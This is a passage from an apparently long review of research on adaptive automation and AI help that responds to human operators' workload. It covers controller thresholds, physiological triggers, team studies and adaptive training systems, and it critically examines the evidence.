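The players who received announcements improved faster but had a lower average score (114 compared with 125). If scores rose steadily, these players started about 18 points behind the others and finished about four behind. They may have improved faster only because they were getting used to the announcements or learning to ignore them. Some players in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later rounds. Fernandes and Sardinha did not test whether players who reported a lower workload learned more. Each "team" was one person and one AI playing for less than six minutes in total.

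*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) likewise found no significant change in NASA-TLX scores when people could see what the AI believed their goals were. They felt they collaborated better, but their performance did not improve.

Studies of individuals have found that busy people overlook a machine's errors and that people sometimes learn less when an AI does part of a task. This suggests that an overloaded team will be slow to learn about its AI, but teams could do better or worse than individuals. A member with time to spare might notice the AI's errors and warn the others. Or the busiest member may be the only one who works with the AI, so nobody else can learn about it.

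A direct test of how workload affects what teams learn would randomly assign some teams a higher workload during their first weeks with an AI, then compare all the teams under the same conditions. It would have to record each member's workload separately. It would also have to test the teams with an AI that sometimes fails, because otherwise a team that has learned only to accept good advice would look as skilled as one that can recognise bad advice.

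Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, have prepared part of such a study. They had 35 people classify simulated vessels in a 12-minute training exercise and three more of the same length, and measured workload and accuracy after each. Accuracy did not change significantly with practice. Workload was slightly lower in training, probably because participants had a chart of the rules in front of them. This stability would make later changes easier to attribute to an AI. The researchers plan to add one that learns from experts' decisions and estimates its own reliability, but participants have so far worked alone and without it.

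## Systems that change the AI's behaviour when workload rises

In nearly all of these team studies, the AI behaved the same way however busy its human partners were. An adaptive system adds a controller, software that compares an estimate of the operator's workload with a set level and changes the AI's behaviour when the estimate crosses it. Chu and Rouse's 1979 computer used the number of waiting tasks as its estimate. Later designers have used signals from the brain, eyes and heart, but even with a better estimate, they still have to decide how the AI should respond and when it should stop.

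### The parts of a controller

The designer chooses what to measure, the threshold that triggers a change, the time window over which the software averages the measurement, how the AI's behaviour changes, and when the help ends. For example, the AI might start grouping alarms by cause when the number waiting for a dispatcher reaches an average of eight over the last 30 seconds, and stop when the average falls below four.

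Researchers used to think of adaptation mainly as moving tasks from the person to the machine. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that a system can also change how much detail it presents or switch between pictures and sound. An AI could cut its diagnosis from a paragraph to a line, or read it aloud while the dispatcher watches the map.

A mistaken change does more harm if it takes work away from the operator. If the AI takes over a substation unnecessarily, the dispatcher loses track of events there and needs time to catch up when the AI hands it back. A change of authority, in which the AI begins to act without approval, is riskier still, because a dispatcher who misses the change may assume the AI will wait for their approval.

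Whether varying help with task demands reduces workload can also depend on the kind of help. *What to Automate* (2013) describes an experiment in which some people received auditory alerts and others received driving automation. The help either stayed constant or varied with task demands. Varying it reduced workload for the people with alerts but increased it for those with driving automation, perhaps because they had to adjust each time their share of the driving changed.

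### Triggers based on events, performance and the body

An event trigger turns on the AI's help when an outside event occurs, such as a storm warning. It needs no sensors and can act before the operator becomes busy. But *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (2013) notes that designers would have to predict most of the conditions that might affect an operator, which is impractical. An event trigger also gives a veteran and a trainee the same help.

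A performance trigger starts help when the operator slows down or makes mistakes. Performance matters in itself, but this trigger often responds too late, as with the dispatcher who answers every alarm correctly until the twentieth. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tried to make such a trigger act earlier. In their simplified air traffic control task, the software counted decisions that solved one conflict between aircraft but created another, which would mean more work later. After a set number of these decisions, it began to suggest solutions, and the participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

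The suggestions made traffic safer and more efficient than without intervention. But more frequent help frustrated participants, made them less willing to accept it and did not improve their workload ratings. IJtsma and colleagues suspect that the software could not infer what people intended. They recommend helping people interpret information while leaving the decisions to them. They also found little earlier research on where to set thresholds, although a lower threshold means more frequent help.

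Bodily signals can be measured continuously and may reveal effort even when performance is good, but they also change for reasons other than workload. In *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types* (2013), a heart-rate trigger changed the division of work far more often than a performance trigger did. Adaptation improved performance on the main task by 6% on average but did not improve performance on a secondary task. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu found that errors depended on the combination of trigger and response. Combining heart rate with a partial change in the automation led to more than twice as many errors as the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. Designers therefore need to choose the trigger and response together.

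*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* lists two further options, a model of the operator's thinking and a hybrid of several triggers, and adds that a colleague could decide when the help starts. It notes that training increases people's capacity in the long run, while fatigue reduces it. A threshold that suits a dispatcher in the first month may therefore be wrong by the sixth month, or by the end of a night shift.

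### Why a single threshold makes help switch on and off

Workload estimates fluctuate, so an estimate near the threshold will cross it repeatedly. In this invented example, help starts when the estimate reaches 70. The columns show whether help is on under three rules for ending it.

| Seconds | Estimate | Ends below 70 | Ends below 50 | Ends below 70, but lasts at least 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
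| 0 | 66 | Off | Off | Off |
| 10 | 71 | On | On | On |
| 20 | 69 | Off | On | On |
| 30 | 72 | On | On | On |
| 40 | 68 | Off | On | Off |
| 50 | 71 | On | On | On |
| 60 | 67 | Off | On | On |
| 70 | 58 | Off | On | On |
| 80 | 49 | Off | Off | Off |

With a single threshold, the AI's help switches on or off six times in 80 seconds. A lower threshold for ending the help reduces this to two, and a minimum duration reduces it to four. Engineers call the gap between two thresholds hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to stop the heating from constantly switching on and off.

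Even a perfectly accurate workload estimate would not stop the help from switching on and off, because the help itself lowers workload. Suppose a dispatcher's workload is 75 and the help reduces it by 15 points, to 60. With a single threshold of 70, the controller withdraws the help, workload returns to 75, and the cycle starts again. If help instead starts above 70 and ends only below 50, it continues until the task becomes easier. Workload without help would then be about 65, too low to trigger the help again. The gap between the two thresholds therefore has to be larger than the effect of the help.

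The disadvantage of two thresholds is that help continues when the dispatcher could manage alone. In the table, it lasts 70 seconds, although only three of the nine readings were above 70. However, IJtsma and colleagues cite experiments in which control of a tracking task passed back and forth at fixed intervals, and more frequent switching raised workload ratings, although it improved performance.

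It can be hard to tell useful adaptation from pointless switching. In *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types*, the level of automation had not settled after 30 minutes. The researchers take this as a sign that adaptation remains relevant over longer periods, but a controller stuck in a cycle would produce the same result.

### An early test with trainee air traffic controllers

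By the 2010s, several laboratories had used bodily signals to trigger automation. *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), for example, reports that help triggered this way significantly improved performance in a complex aviation task. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes a later test in a realistic air traffic simulator, with 12 students near the end of a three-year course at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

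The students wore scalp electrodes. Software measured theta rhythms at the front of the head and alpha rhythms further back, combined them into an index of workload and averaged it over 30 seconds. To calibrate the index, each student first handled three minutes of light traffic and three of heavy traffic, and the software looked for the threshold that best separated the two.

When the index rose above the threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The students still made all the decisions. Each completed one 15-minute scenario with this help available and one without it, in random order. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five.

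In the calibration recordings, the software distinguished light from heavy traffic with about 75% accuracy. This figure may be inflated in the same way as Shahriar's, because the software analysed two-second pieces that shared 94% of their data with their neighbours. However, the live index averaged many pieces, so it may have been more reliable than any one of them.

The help came on significantly more often in heavy traffic, as intended. Students also responded faster in the scenario with help (p = 0.045). Response time was the average of seven interaction times, such as the time to pass an aircraft to the next sector, adjusted for the number of aircraft. NASA-TLX ratings were lower with help, but not significantly (p = 0.068). Students gave one rating for the whole scenario, which could have hidden a benefit during heavy traffic.

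Aricò and colleagues say that the questionnaire confirmed the reduction in workload, which overstates a non-significant result (p = 0.068). The evidence for faster responses (p = 0.045) is only slightly stronger. The researchers ran seven main tests, and the smallest p-value was 0.03.

The brain index was also lower in heavy traffic when help was available. This is weak confirmation because the index itself triggered the help, and a screen with fewer aircraft might affect brain rhythms directly. The comparison was with no help, so it is also unclear whether the timing of the help mattered. A more conspicuous collision warning might speed up responses even if it were always on. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could leave people underloaded, but they did not test this.

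### Robots that respond to the pupil

In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues built a system for a team of two people and two robots that detects the people's workload from pupil size alone. Light affects pupil size more than thinking does, so the researchers first calibrated the system for each person. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset whose screen went from black to white in 18 steps, and the software fitted a curve that predicted each person's pupil size from brightness.

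During a task, the software discards impossible readings (below 0.8 or above 10 millimetres), fills the gaps and subtracts the pupil size it would expect from the light alone. It smooths what remains, squares it so that large changes stand out, and smooths it again. The threshold comes from a five-minute practice task that gets steadily harder:

threshold = mean of the processed signal + 2 × its standard deviation

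Suppose a person's processed signal averages 0.04 in practice, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold is 0.04 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.10. If the pupil is 0.4 millimetres wider than the light would explain, squaring gives 0.16 and the software classifies workload as high. But a pupil 0.4 millimetres narrower than expected also gives 0.16, so an error in the correction for light could also lead the software to classify workload as high.

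The software checks the signal every 30 seconds and compares its highest value in that window with the threshold. This makes high readings much more common than "two standard deviations above the mean" suggests. If the signal followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of single values would exceed the threshold. With ten independent values per window, at least one would exceed it in 21% of windows. The robots respond if either person's workload is high, which raises the figure to 37%, even if neither person is busier than during practice. Real values are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative.

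The team worked on a simulated space station orbiting Mars, where power tubes kept failing. For each repair, a person had to switch the tube off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it back on. The people also had to listen to reports from a rover and mark rock formations on a map, which the robots could not do. Each ten-minute run included 24 tube repairs and 45 map reports, and these came faster as the run went on.

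Normally, the robots patrolled the station's three wings and announced which wing had a damaged tube, but not which tube. In adaptive mode, a robot that found a damaged tube announced its exact location, waited beside it and reminded the people to switch it off. While the robot waited, it could not find damage elsewhere. Adaptive mode lasted at least 30 seconds.

Each pair did one run with robots that could enter adaptive mode and one with robots that could not. Aygun and colleagues excluded eight of the 24 pairs because of technical problems and another three because neither person ever crossed the threshold. The table shows averages for the remaining 13.

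| | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.46 | 8.54 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.23 | 9.23 |
| Station health at the end | 37.08 | 47.92 |
| Rocks marked correctly | 16.62 | 20.23 |
| Rock reports missed | 28.00 | 24.08 |

The differences in repairs, broken tubes and station health were statistically significant, but those on the map task were not. Excluding the three pairs makes sense for testing the robots' adaptive behaviour, but it overstates what the whole system would achieve. If those pairs gained nothing, the average gain across all 16 pairs would be about 3.3 repairs, compared with 4.1 among the 13.

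Pairs also improved with practice, making about 2.9 more repairs in their second run than in their first after accounting for which robots they had. Practice does not explain the advantage of the adaptive robots, which increased from 4.1 repairs to 4.7 after adjusting for the order of the runs. This increase implies that more pairs had the adaptive robots first, when they had less practice. The gain from ten minutes' experience was still about 60% as large as the gain from the adaptive behaviour.

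### Did it matter when the help came?

Aygun and colleagues conclude that adapting robots to human workload can improve team performance. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that these teams did better when robots often gave exact locations and waited beside damaged tubes. The adaptive robots spent 80% of their time in adaptive mode. If the two people crossed their workload thresholds independently, each would need to do so in only 55% of checks to produce that figure. Help given that often may improve performance because it is useful in itself, regardless of the workload measured from people's pupils.

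Aygun and colleagues say that robots always in adaptive mode would have done worse because they would have stopped looking for new damage. This is plausible, but no group had such robots, and no group received the same help at times unrelated to workload. The researchers also report no questionnaire or other measure of whether the adaptive robots lowered workload.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. All did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In the first group, each person's own brain activity determined the switches. Each person in the second group, a "yoked" control, received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group, and those in the third received a random sequence. The first group tracked more accurately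 and reported lower workload than either of the others.

This is better evidence that timing matters, because the yoked group had the same number and length of automatic periods. But switches unrelated to a person's state may disrupt their work, for example by returning control at a bad moment. The result therefore shows that well-timed switches work better than badly timed ones, but not whether they work better than leaving the automation on.

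A fair test of the space-station robots would need four versions: never adaptive, always adaptive, adaptive when workload is high, and adaptive on a timetable copied from another pair. It would also need a stricter workload threshold, so that the robots adapt less often. If two pairs' robots are each in adaptive mode 80% of the time, they will be in the same mode 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the test would need many pairs to detect a difference between the last two versions. If the robots adapted half of the time, the overlap would fall to 50%.

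### Showing people each other's workload

A system can also let the team decide how to respond. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* (Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a cockpit display that rates the workload of each of two pilots as low, medium or high and shows a five-minute history. The display recommends sharing tasks when one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low, but the pilots decide whether to do so.

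Six men, only one of them a licensed pilot, each did simple flight tasks with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Either person could offer to take over the radio task or ask the other to take it. The researchers regularly made the workload unequal, and if the participant did nothing for a minute, the partner usually stepped in. With the display, the average time participants spent with an unequal workload fell from 190 to 125 seconds per run with one starting division of tasks, and from 212 to 161 with the other. They also made more correct requests to share work, but their performance on the tasks did not change significantly.

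Everyone did the runs without the display first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although participants had lengthy training beforehand. The display was also more accurate than a real one would be, because Dorneich and colleagues set the workload through the speed of the tasks instead of measuring it, and the display showed the level they had set. If a detector were often wrong, pilots might pass tasks back and forth unnecessarily or learn to ignore it.

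The approach has an advantage over an automatic controller because pilots can take account of things that no sensor records, such as a colleague who is busy but about to finish. However, reading the display requires attention from people who may have little to spare. In a pair, the less busy pilot can read it and offer help even if the overloaded one never looks at it, but a person working alone with an AI has no colleague to do this. Participants said the display made them less worried that offering to share a task would disturb their partner.

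### Moving work between people

In *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023), Jo, Wang and colleagues used software to divide work between teammates. Sixteen pairs watched video from six small robots and clicked on any abnormal objects. They gained a point for each correct click and lost three for each wrong one. When one person seemed overloaded, the software could move some of their camera views to their partner.

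The pairs tried eight ways of dividing the cameras. The software could base changes on people's own workload ratings, predictions from sensors and a webcam, or both, and could either make the changes directly or ask for approval first. For comparison, pairs also worked with a fixed division, either imposed on them or agreed between them beforehand. In this table of average team scores, 1 is the overall average.

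| How the cameras were divided | Without approval or discussion | With approval or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole run | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Changed using people's ratings | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Changed using sensors | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Changed using both | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Jo and colleagues conclude that their software improved performance, but the differences within each column were significant only at a lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.0995 and 0.084), which they justify by calling the study exploratory. Workload ratings after the runs did not differ significantly between methods. Pairs who discussed the division and then kept it scored 1.03, almost the same as with the best version of the software, and needed no sensors.

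The software had learned by trial and error on simulated people, whose performance followed an inverted U as their workload rose. It beat random changes in that simulation, but this is a weak test because the simulated people followed the same curve it had trained on. No real pairs worked with random changes, so this experiment also lacks the control that would show whether the timing of the changes mattered.

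### Why detecting overload does not justify intervening

All these designs assume that if an operator is shown to be overloaded, a particular response will help. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, considers this inference poorly supported. Aygun and colleagues give an example of a response that would not help. If a robot stopped moving whenever its human partners were busy, they would have to look for broken tubes themselves, which would keep them busy and the robot stationary.

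Vogl, a researcher at a US Army aeromedical laboratory, proposes dividing an adaptive system into six layers. Evidence must pass a test at each layer before it can influence the next. The table applies the layers to a hypothetical pilot about to line up with a runway.

| Layer | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Do the measurements cover what the system has to predict? | Yes: they include brain, eyes, heart, controls and flight path |
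| Signal quality | Which readings are reliable? | All but the brain signal, which head movements have spoiled |
| Baseline and context | Are the readings unusual for this person and task? | No: some extra activity is normal during an approach |
| Mental state | Do they support a specific label? | No: they fit both productive concentration and strain |
| Forecast | Is a particular problem likely soon? | No: the risk of drifting off course is low |
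| Policy | Is any permitted action better than waiting? | No: the system does nothing |

In Vogl's example, the system acts only when the pilot's gaze narrows, radio replies slow down and the aircraft begins to drift. A simpler controller might have stepped in earlier, because the pilot's body was more active than usual. The system still cannot tell fatigue from high workload, so it predicts the risk of going off course directly from the readings, without deciding which of the two is present. Because the predicted risk is now high, the system postpones a minor reminder until the aircraft has lined up. It does not take over the controls, because the prediction gives no evidence that doing so would be safer.

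Vogl points out that a forecast normally assumes present conditions will continue, so it cannot predict what will happen once the system changes them. Improvement afterwards does not prove that the response worked, because the aircraft might have lined up just as well with the reminder on the screen. If the sensors fail, the absence of a forecast does not mean the pilot is safe, so the system needs a separate plan for sensor failure.

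The harm from a mistaken response also matters. In the earlier example, only 25% of the detector's alarms were correct, so there were three false alarms for every correct one. Acting on every alarm is therefore worthwhile on average only if the benefit of needed help is more than three times the harm of unneeded help. Postponing a reminder could easily meet this condition, but taking control from a pilot might not be worthwhile even with a far better detector.

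To measure the benefit in this calculation, researchers would have to randomly give help after some alarms and withhold it after others, then compare the outcomes. A study of detection accuracy cannot measure it. For high-risk responses, researchers would have to run the experiment in a simulator.

The six-layer proposal has no experimental support, and Vogl says the added complexity is unjustified if simpler systems work as well. Checking each layer for each job would be expensive, and serious errors may be too rare to show whether a forecast is accurate. The layers also create a new way to fail, since a system that requires strong evidence at every step may stay silent when a pilot needs help. Vogl therefore wants tests to count missed opportunities to help as well as false alarms.

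Vogl also lists how well people recover or override the system as an outcome to test. The experiments by Aricò and colleagues, Aygun and colleagues, and Jo and colleagues compared performance with and without adaptive help, but none tested how well people coped when help they had come to expect suddenly stopped.

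## Adjusting help and difficulty so that people learn

People's ability to cope when help stops depends partly on what they practised while they had it. A controller designed for performance adds help when workload is high and withdraws it when workload falls, while one designed for learning also adds challenge when workload is low. On a quiet evening, for example, the learning controller might prompt a dispatcher to diagnose a fault before showing its own diagnosis, or replay an old network failure as an exercise.

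*CLAd-VR* (Matam, Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a controller for trainee machinists, who practise drilling in virtual reality while an EEG headset estimates their workload. When workload is high, the help depends on what seems to be confusing them. Arrows point to a part they cannot find, ghostly hands demonstrate a step, and a voice explains what a tool is for. When workload is low, the software removes guidance and makes the task harder. It may misplace a block for the trainee to find, give only the coordinates of a hole and leave the planning to the trainee, or set a time limit. Matam and colleagues have not yet tested the system's effect on learning.

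These challenges probably differ in value. Finding a misplaced block gives trainees practice at catching errors, a skill operators will need. A time limit also raises workload, but it may mainly teach trainees to hurry. A workload sensor could not distinguish between these two kinds of challenge.

### How a steady workload can hide a loss of skill

An invented model of the slow loop shows why keeping workload on target is not enough. Suppose an AI always leaves a person an amount of work equal to 1.5 times their skill and does the rest itself. If workload depends on the ratio of work to skill, it stays constant, at a reading of, say, 60 out of 100. In each period, the person gains skill by working and loses some by forgetting:

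change in skill = 0.1 × work − 0.6

Someone with a skill of 5 gets 7.5 units of work, so they gain 0.75 from learning and lose 0.6 to forgetting, and their skill rises by 0.15. Someone with a skill of 3 gets 4.5 units, so their skill falls by 0.15. The threshold is a skill of 4, where the person gets 6 units and learning balances forgetting.

| Period | Stronger person's skill | Weaker person's skill | Workload reading for both |
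|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 60 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 60 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 60 |

The workload reading stays the same for both people, so it doesn't indicate whether their skill is rising or falling. The AI gives people more work as they improve, as a learning controller should. But below a skill of 4, the amount of work that keeps a person comfortably busy provides too little practice to make up for forgetting.

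A lower workload target makes this worse. If the AI left people work equal to only 1.2 times their skill, the workload reading would be 48 and the tipping point would rise to 5. To stop the decline of someone with a skill of 3, the AI would have to leave them work equal to twice their skill, which would raise the reading to 80. More effective practice could also stop the decline without adding strain. If each unit of work added 0.15 to skill instead of 0.1, the weaker person would improve at the original reading of 60.

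The tipping point depends on assuming that everyone forgets the same amount. If people instead lost a fixed percentage of their skill, everyone with the same target would move in the same direction. We still couldn't tell the direction from the workload reading, because it would depend on how fast people learn and forget.

### Adding challenge when workload is low

*Learn Piano with BACh* (Yuksel, Oleson and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system of this kind, an adaptive piano tutor. Sixteen people, mostly beginners, each had 15 minutes to learn one Bach chorale with the tutor and 15 minutes to learn another in their own way. The tutor began with one of the chorale's four lines of music and added another when fNIRS sensors on the forehead indicated that workload had fallen below a threshold.

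Yuksel and colleagues' tutor never made the music easier, because they reasoned that high workload could mean either that a learner was overwhelmed or that the learner was making productive effort, which an interruption would spoil. They also had to set a separate workload threshold for each person and each level, because a fixed threshold suited some learners but others never triggered it.

At the end of each session, participants played the whole chorale once. They made fewer errors, missed fewer notes and played faster after using the tutor, and only one of the 16 made fewer errors after learning in their own way. The researchers tested eight measures, which increases the risk of a chance result, but the differences in errors and tempo would remain significant even after a strict correction for this.

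The final performance tested what people could play once the tutor had stopped adding lines, but it came straight after practice, with no later test. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the workload signal, because the tutor may have helped simply by introducing the lines one at a time. Without the tutor, learners saw the full score from the start and divided it up themselves, usually beginning with the right hand. On average, the tutor spent about one minute on the first level, three on the second and four on the third. A timer could follow that schedule without sensors, and the researchers suggest testing level changes at random intervals.

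In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025) tested a trainer that could also make its task easier. They analysed data from 51 people who played a virtual-reality game in which they destroyed blue and yellow cubes with a pointer of the matching colour. After each one-minute level, software used eye movements, pulse and skin conductance to classify the level as too easy, just right or too difficult. At first, cubes of each colour appeared 2.6 seconds apart. The software shortened this gap by 0.3 seconds after a level it classified as too easy and lengthened it by the same amount after one it classified as too difficult. After a "just right" level, it shortened the gap by 0.1 seconds so that the game kept getting harder.

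For comparison, each person also played with their own ratings controlling the difficulty, without knowing it. Both methods ended at nearly the same difficulty when people only had to destroy cubes. When they also had to add up numbers they heard, the gap ended at 1.73 seconds under the software's control and 1.98 seconds under their own ratings. Because scores adjusted for difficulty were about the same, Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that busy people underestimate what they can handle. Without that adjustment, people destroyed 90% of the cubes under the software's control and 93% under their own.

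The software may not have detected spare capacity. It matched people's ratings only 36.7% of the time. People rated about 57% of levels "just right", so a program that always answered "just right" would have matched them more often. That program would also have shortened the gap to 1.9 seconds by the eighth and last level, close to where the software ended. The software often classified "just right" levels as too easy, which made the game harder for reasons unrelated to players' capacity.

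People improved at the same rate under both methods, so there is no sign that the harder levels taught them more. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured improvement during the game, while the difficulty was still adapting, and did not test people later or without the system. Because the control used people's own ratings, the experiment suggests that sensors could replace asking people about difficulty, but it does not show that adapting to workload is better than a fixed schedule.

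### Adding help as well as challenge

*GuideAI* (Shukla, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of adjustment in a tutor based on a large language model. An eye tracker, a wristband and a camera monitored the learner, and the software also checked their handwritten notes. When workload seemed high, the tutor paused or broke the material into smaller pieces. When workload was low and the learner seemed engaged, it asked harder questions or gave less guidance.

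In the evaluation, 25 people studied one topic with GuideAI and another with an ordinary AI tutor, at least a day apart. They used text, images, audio and video in turn and took a quiz after each.

| Material | Problem-solving, GuideAI | Problem-solving, ordinary tutor | Recall, GuideAI | Recall, ordinary tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75% | 52% | 65% | 64% |
| Images | 78% | 48% | 82% | 62% |
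| Audio | 70% | 59% | 70% | 52% |
| Video | 72% | 68% | 72% | 70% |

GuideAI's users scored higher on every quiz and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. This is encouraging because a tutor that did the thinking for them would probably have lowered both effort and quiz scores. However, the paper's text and chart are inconsistent about which differences in quiz scores were statistically significant.

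The quizzes immediately followed each part of the lesson, and learners took no later test without the system. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long the gains last or whether learners would come to depend on the help.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the workload signal, because GuideAI did much more than respond to workload. It corrected misconceptions in learners' notes, redirected their attention, and prompted them to breathe slowly or sit up straight. Correcting notes could improve quiz scores without any sensor on the body. The researchers compared workload ratings when different kinds of help were active, but they did not randomly switch off each kind and compare quiz scores.

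Like the workload estimate Aygun and colleagues used for their robots, GuideAI's published formula ignores whether a signal rises or falls. If a bright screen narrowed a learner's pupils, the tutor could therefore simplify a lesson the learner already found easy.

### Testing whether the workload signal helps

A more useful comparison would vary the difficulty of training for both groups, but base it on workload for only one. van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, came close to this with 15 novice military pilots. Each pilot flew five two-minute trials in which EEG estimates of workload determined the next level of difficulty, and five in which difficulty rose from the easiest level to the hardest. The harder levels added fog, a failed instrument or a misleading line of clouds.

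Flight performance, workload ratings and engagement did not differ significantly. One reason may be that the adaptive system often failed to adapt. For five pilots, the software gave the same workload classification on every trial, whatever the difficulty. The adaptive sequence began at level 3, so a pilot always classified as having low workload would in effect have flown a fixed sequence of levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5.

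The software had learned from six other pilots, whose workload the researchers had raised with a listening task instead of poor visibility. Van Weelden and colleagues suspect that it had learned to detect the extra listening rather than workload in general. They measured performance only during training, so the experiment does not show what pilots could do later. They also recommend a control group for whom the difficulty seems to adapt but does not depend on the pilot. Ten of the 15 pilots preferred the adaptive version once they knew which one it was, which shows why such a control is needed.

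A workload signal also has to improve on the simpler method of making training harder when people perform well. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes mixed results for adaptive training in professional simulators, but also a study in which airport-style X-ray screeners nearly doubled their performance after adaptive training.

*Neuroadaptive Training via fNIRS in Flight Simulators* compared a group that progressed according to performance alone with one that progressed according to performance and a brain-based estimate of workload. In a landing task and a situation-awareness task, the group with the brain signal reached higher levels and performed better. In a third task, the performance-only group was ahead midway through training but did worse by the end, apparently because it had progressed too quickly.

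This is the best evidence here that a workload signal can improve training, because both groups had adaptive difficulty. But the groups also progressed at different speeds. A yoked control group, like the one in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, would show whether each person's own readings mattered or only the pace. The results also cover only performance during training.

### Showing people how much work they hand over

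Maier and colleagues tried to protect learning without estimating workload. In their fractions experiment, 558 of the 704 people could use an AI assistant, and some of the 558 also had feedback, a points system or both. The feedback after each practice problem covered how people had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. It didn't include advice on how much help to request next. Under the points system, people earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no help or only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer.

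Feedback multiplied the odds of requesting a complete answer by 0.47, so someone who would otherwise have requested one on 20% of problems would do so on about 11%. It also multiplied the odds of solving a problem in the unaided test by 1.51, which would raise a 60% chance of success to 69%. The groups' average success rates differed less, at about 66% with feedback and 60% without, partly because the same change in odds has little effect on the success rates of people who solve nearly every problem or almost none.

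The evidence for both effects is modest. The plausible ranges run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test success. The results counted as significant because the researchers had planned to test only for effects in the expected direction. They detected no effect of the points on either outcome, but those estimates are also too imprecise to rule one out.

Feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for complete answers on one problem after another. About the same proportion of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback alone (38%) as with the AI alone (39%). But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those without it. Points, by contrast, discouraged people from using the assistant at all. When people with points but no feedback used it, they still asked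 for the complete answer on 63% of those problems, compared with 51% for those with feedback alone.

People who never had AI did about as well on the test as those with feedback. Feedback may prevent some of the harm from offloading, but this experiment gives no evidence that people learn more with an AI and feedback than by practising alone. People took the test without help and right away, so the results cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Because the comparison groups had the same assistant, the experiment isolates the effect of the feedback, but it doesn't show which part of the feedback mattered.

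In the slow-loop model, this approach changes how much work people do, which determines whether their skill rises or falls. It could still fail if people did more of the work but learned little from it, as may have happened in the points-only group.

### What to measure alongside workload

To know whether its members are learning, a team needs to track their unaided performance, the share of the work they do, and the errors they catch. In this invented example, two dispatchers have the same workload reading in January and June, and the same results in January.

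| Measure | Both in January | Dispatcher A in June | Dispatcher B in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload reading | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Faults diagnosed correctly without AI | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| Diagnoses made before seeing the AI's | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Planted AI errors caught | 60% | 75% | 40% |

A controller that used only workload would treat the two dispatchers identically. The other measures suggest that B needs more practice, even though B's workload is on target.

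Unaided performance is the most direct measure of skill, but measuring it requires regular tests without the AI, which a control room could run on a simulator. If a dispatcher's true success rate is 80%, the score on a test of only 20 faults will typically be off by about nine percentage points. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% reliably, a team would need about 290 faults in each period. It could combine results from several dispatchers, but then one person's decline might not show in the total.

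The share of work is easier to record continuously. Maier and colleagues used software to sort each problem into one of four levels by how much help the person had requested: none, guidance, an intermediate result or the complete answer. A control room could similarly record who first identified the cause of each fault. The record also needs to include how difficult each fault was to diagnose, because a dispatcher who diagnoses many easy faults and leaves the hard ones to the AI may have a high share and still lose the skills that matter most.

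Teams should measure errors caught as a proportion of known errors. If a dispatcher catches ten of the AI's mistakes in January and five in June, the AI may have improved or the dispatcher may have stopped checking. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, solves this problem, but the team must remove any missed errors before they affect the network.

The measures are more useful together because different combinations of results can call for different remedies. If B could still diagnose faults well without the AI but caught fewer of the AI's errors, complacency would be a more likely cause than lost skill, and B would need to check the AI's work more rather than practise more. If B's unaided performance fell while B's share of the work stayed the same, the work might have become too easy or repetitive for B to learn from it.

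The team could then use workload to decide when B practises, and the other measures to decide how much. During a network failure, the AI would still help as soon as B was overloaded. On a quiet evening, it would leave more diagnoses to B, even if this pushed the workload reading above its usual target.
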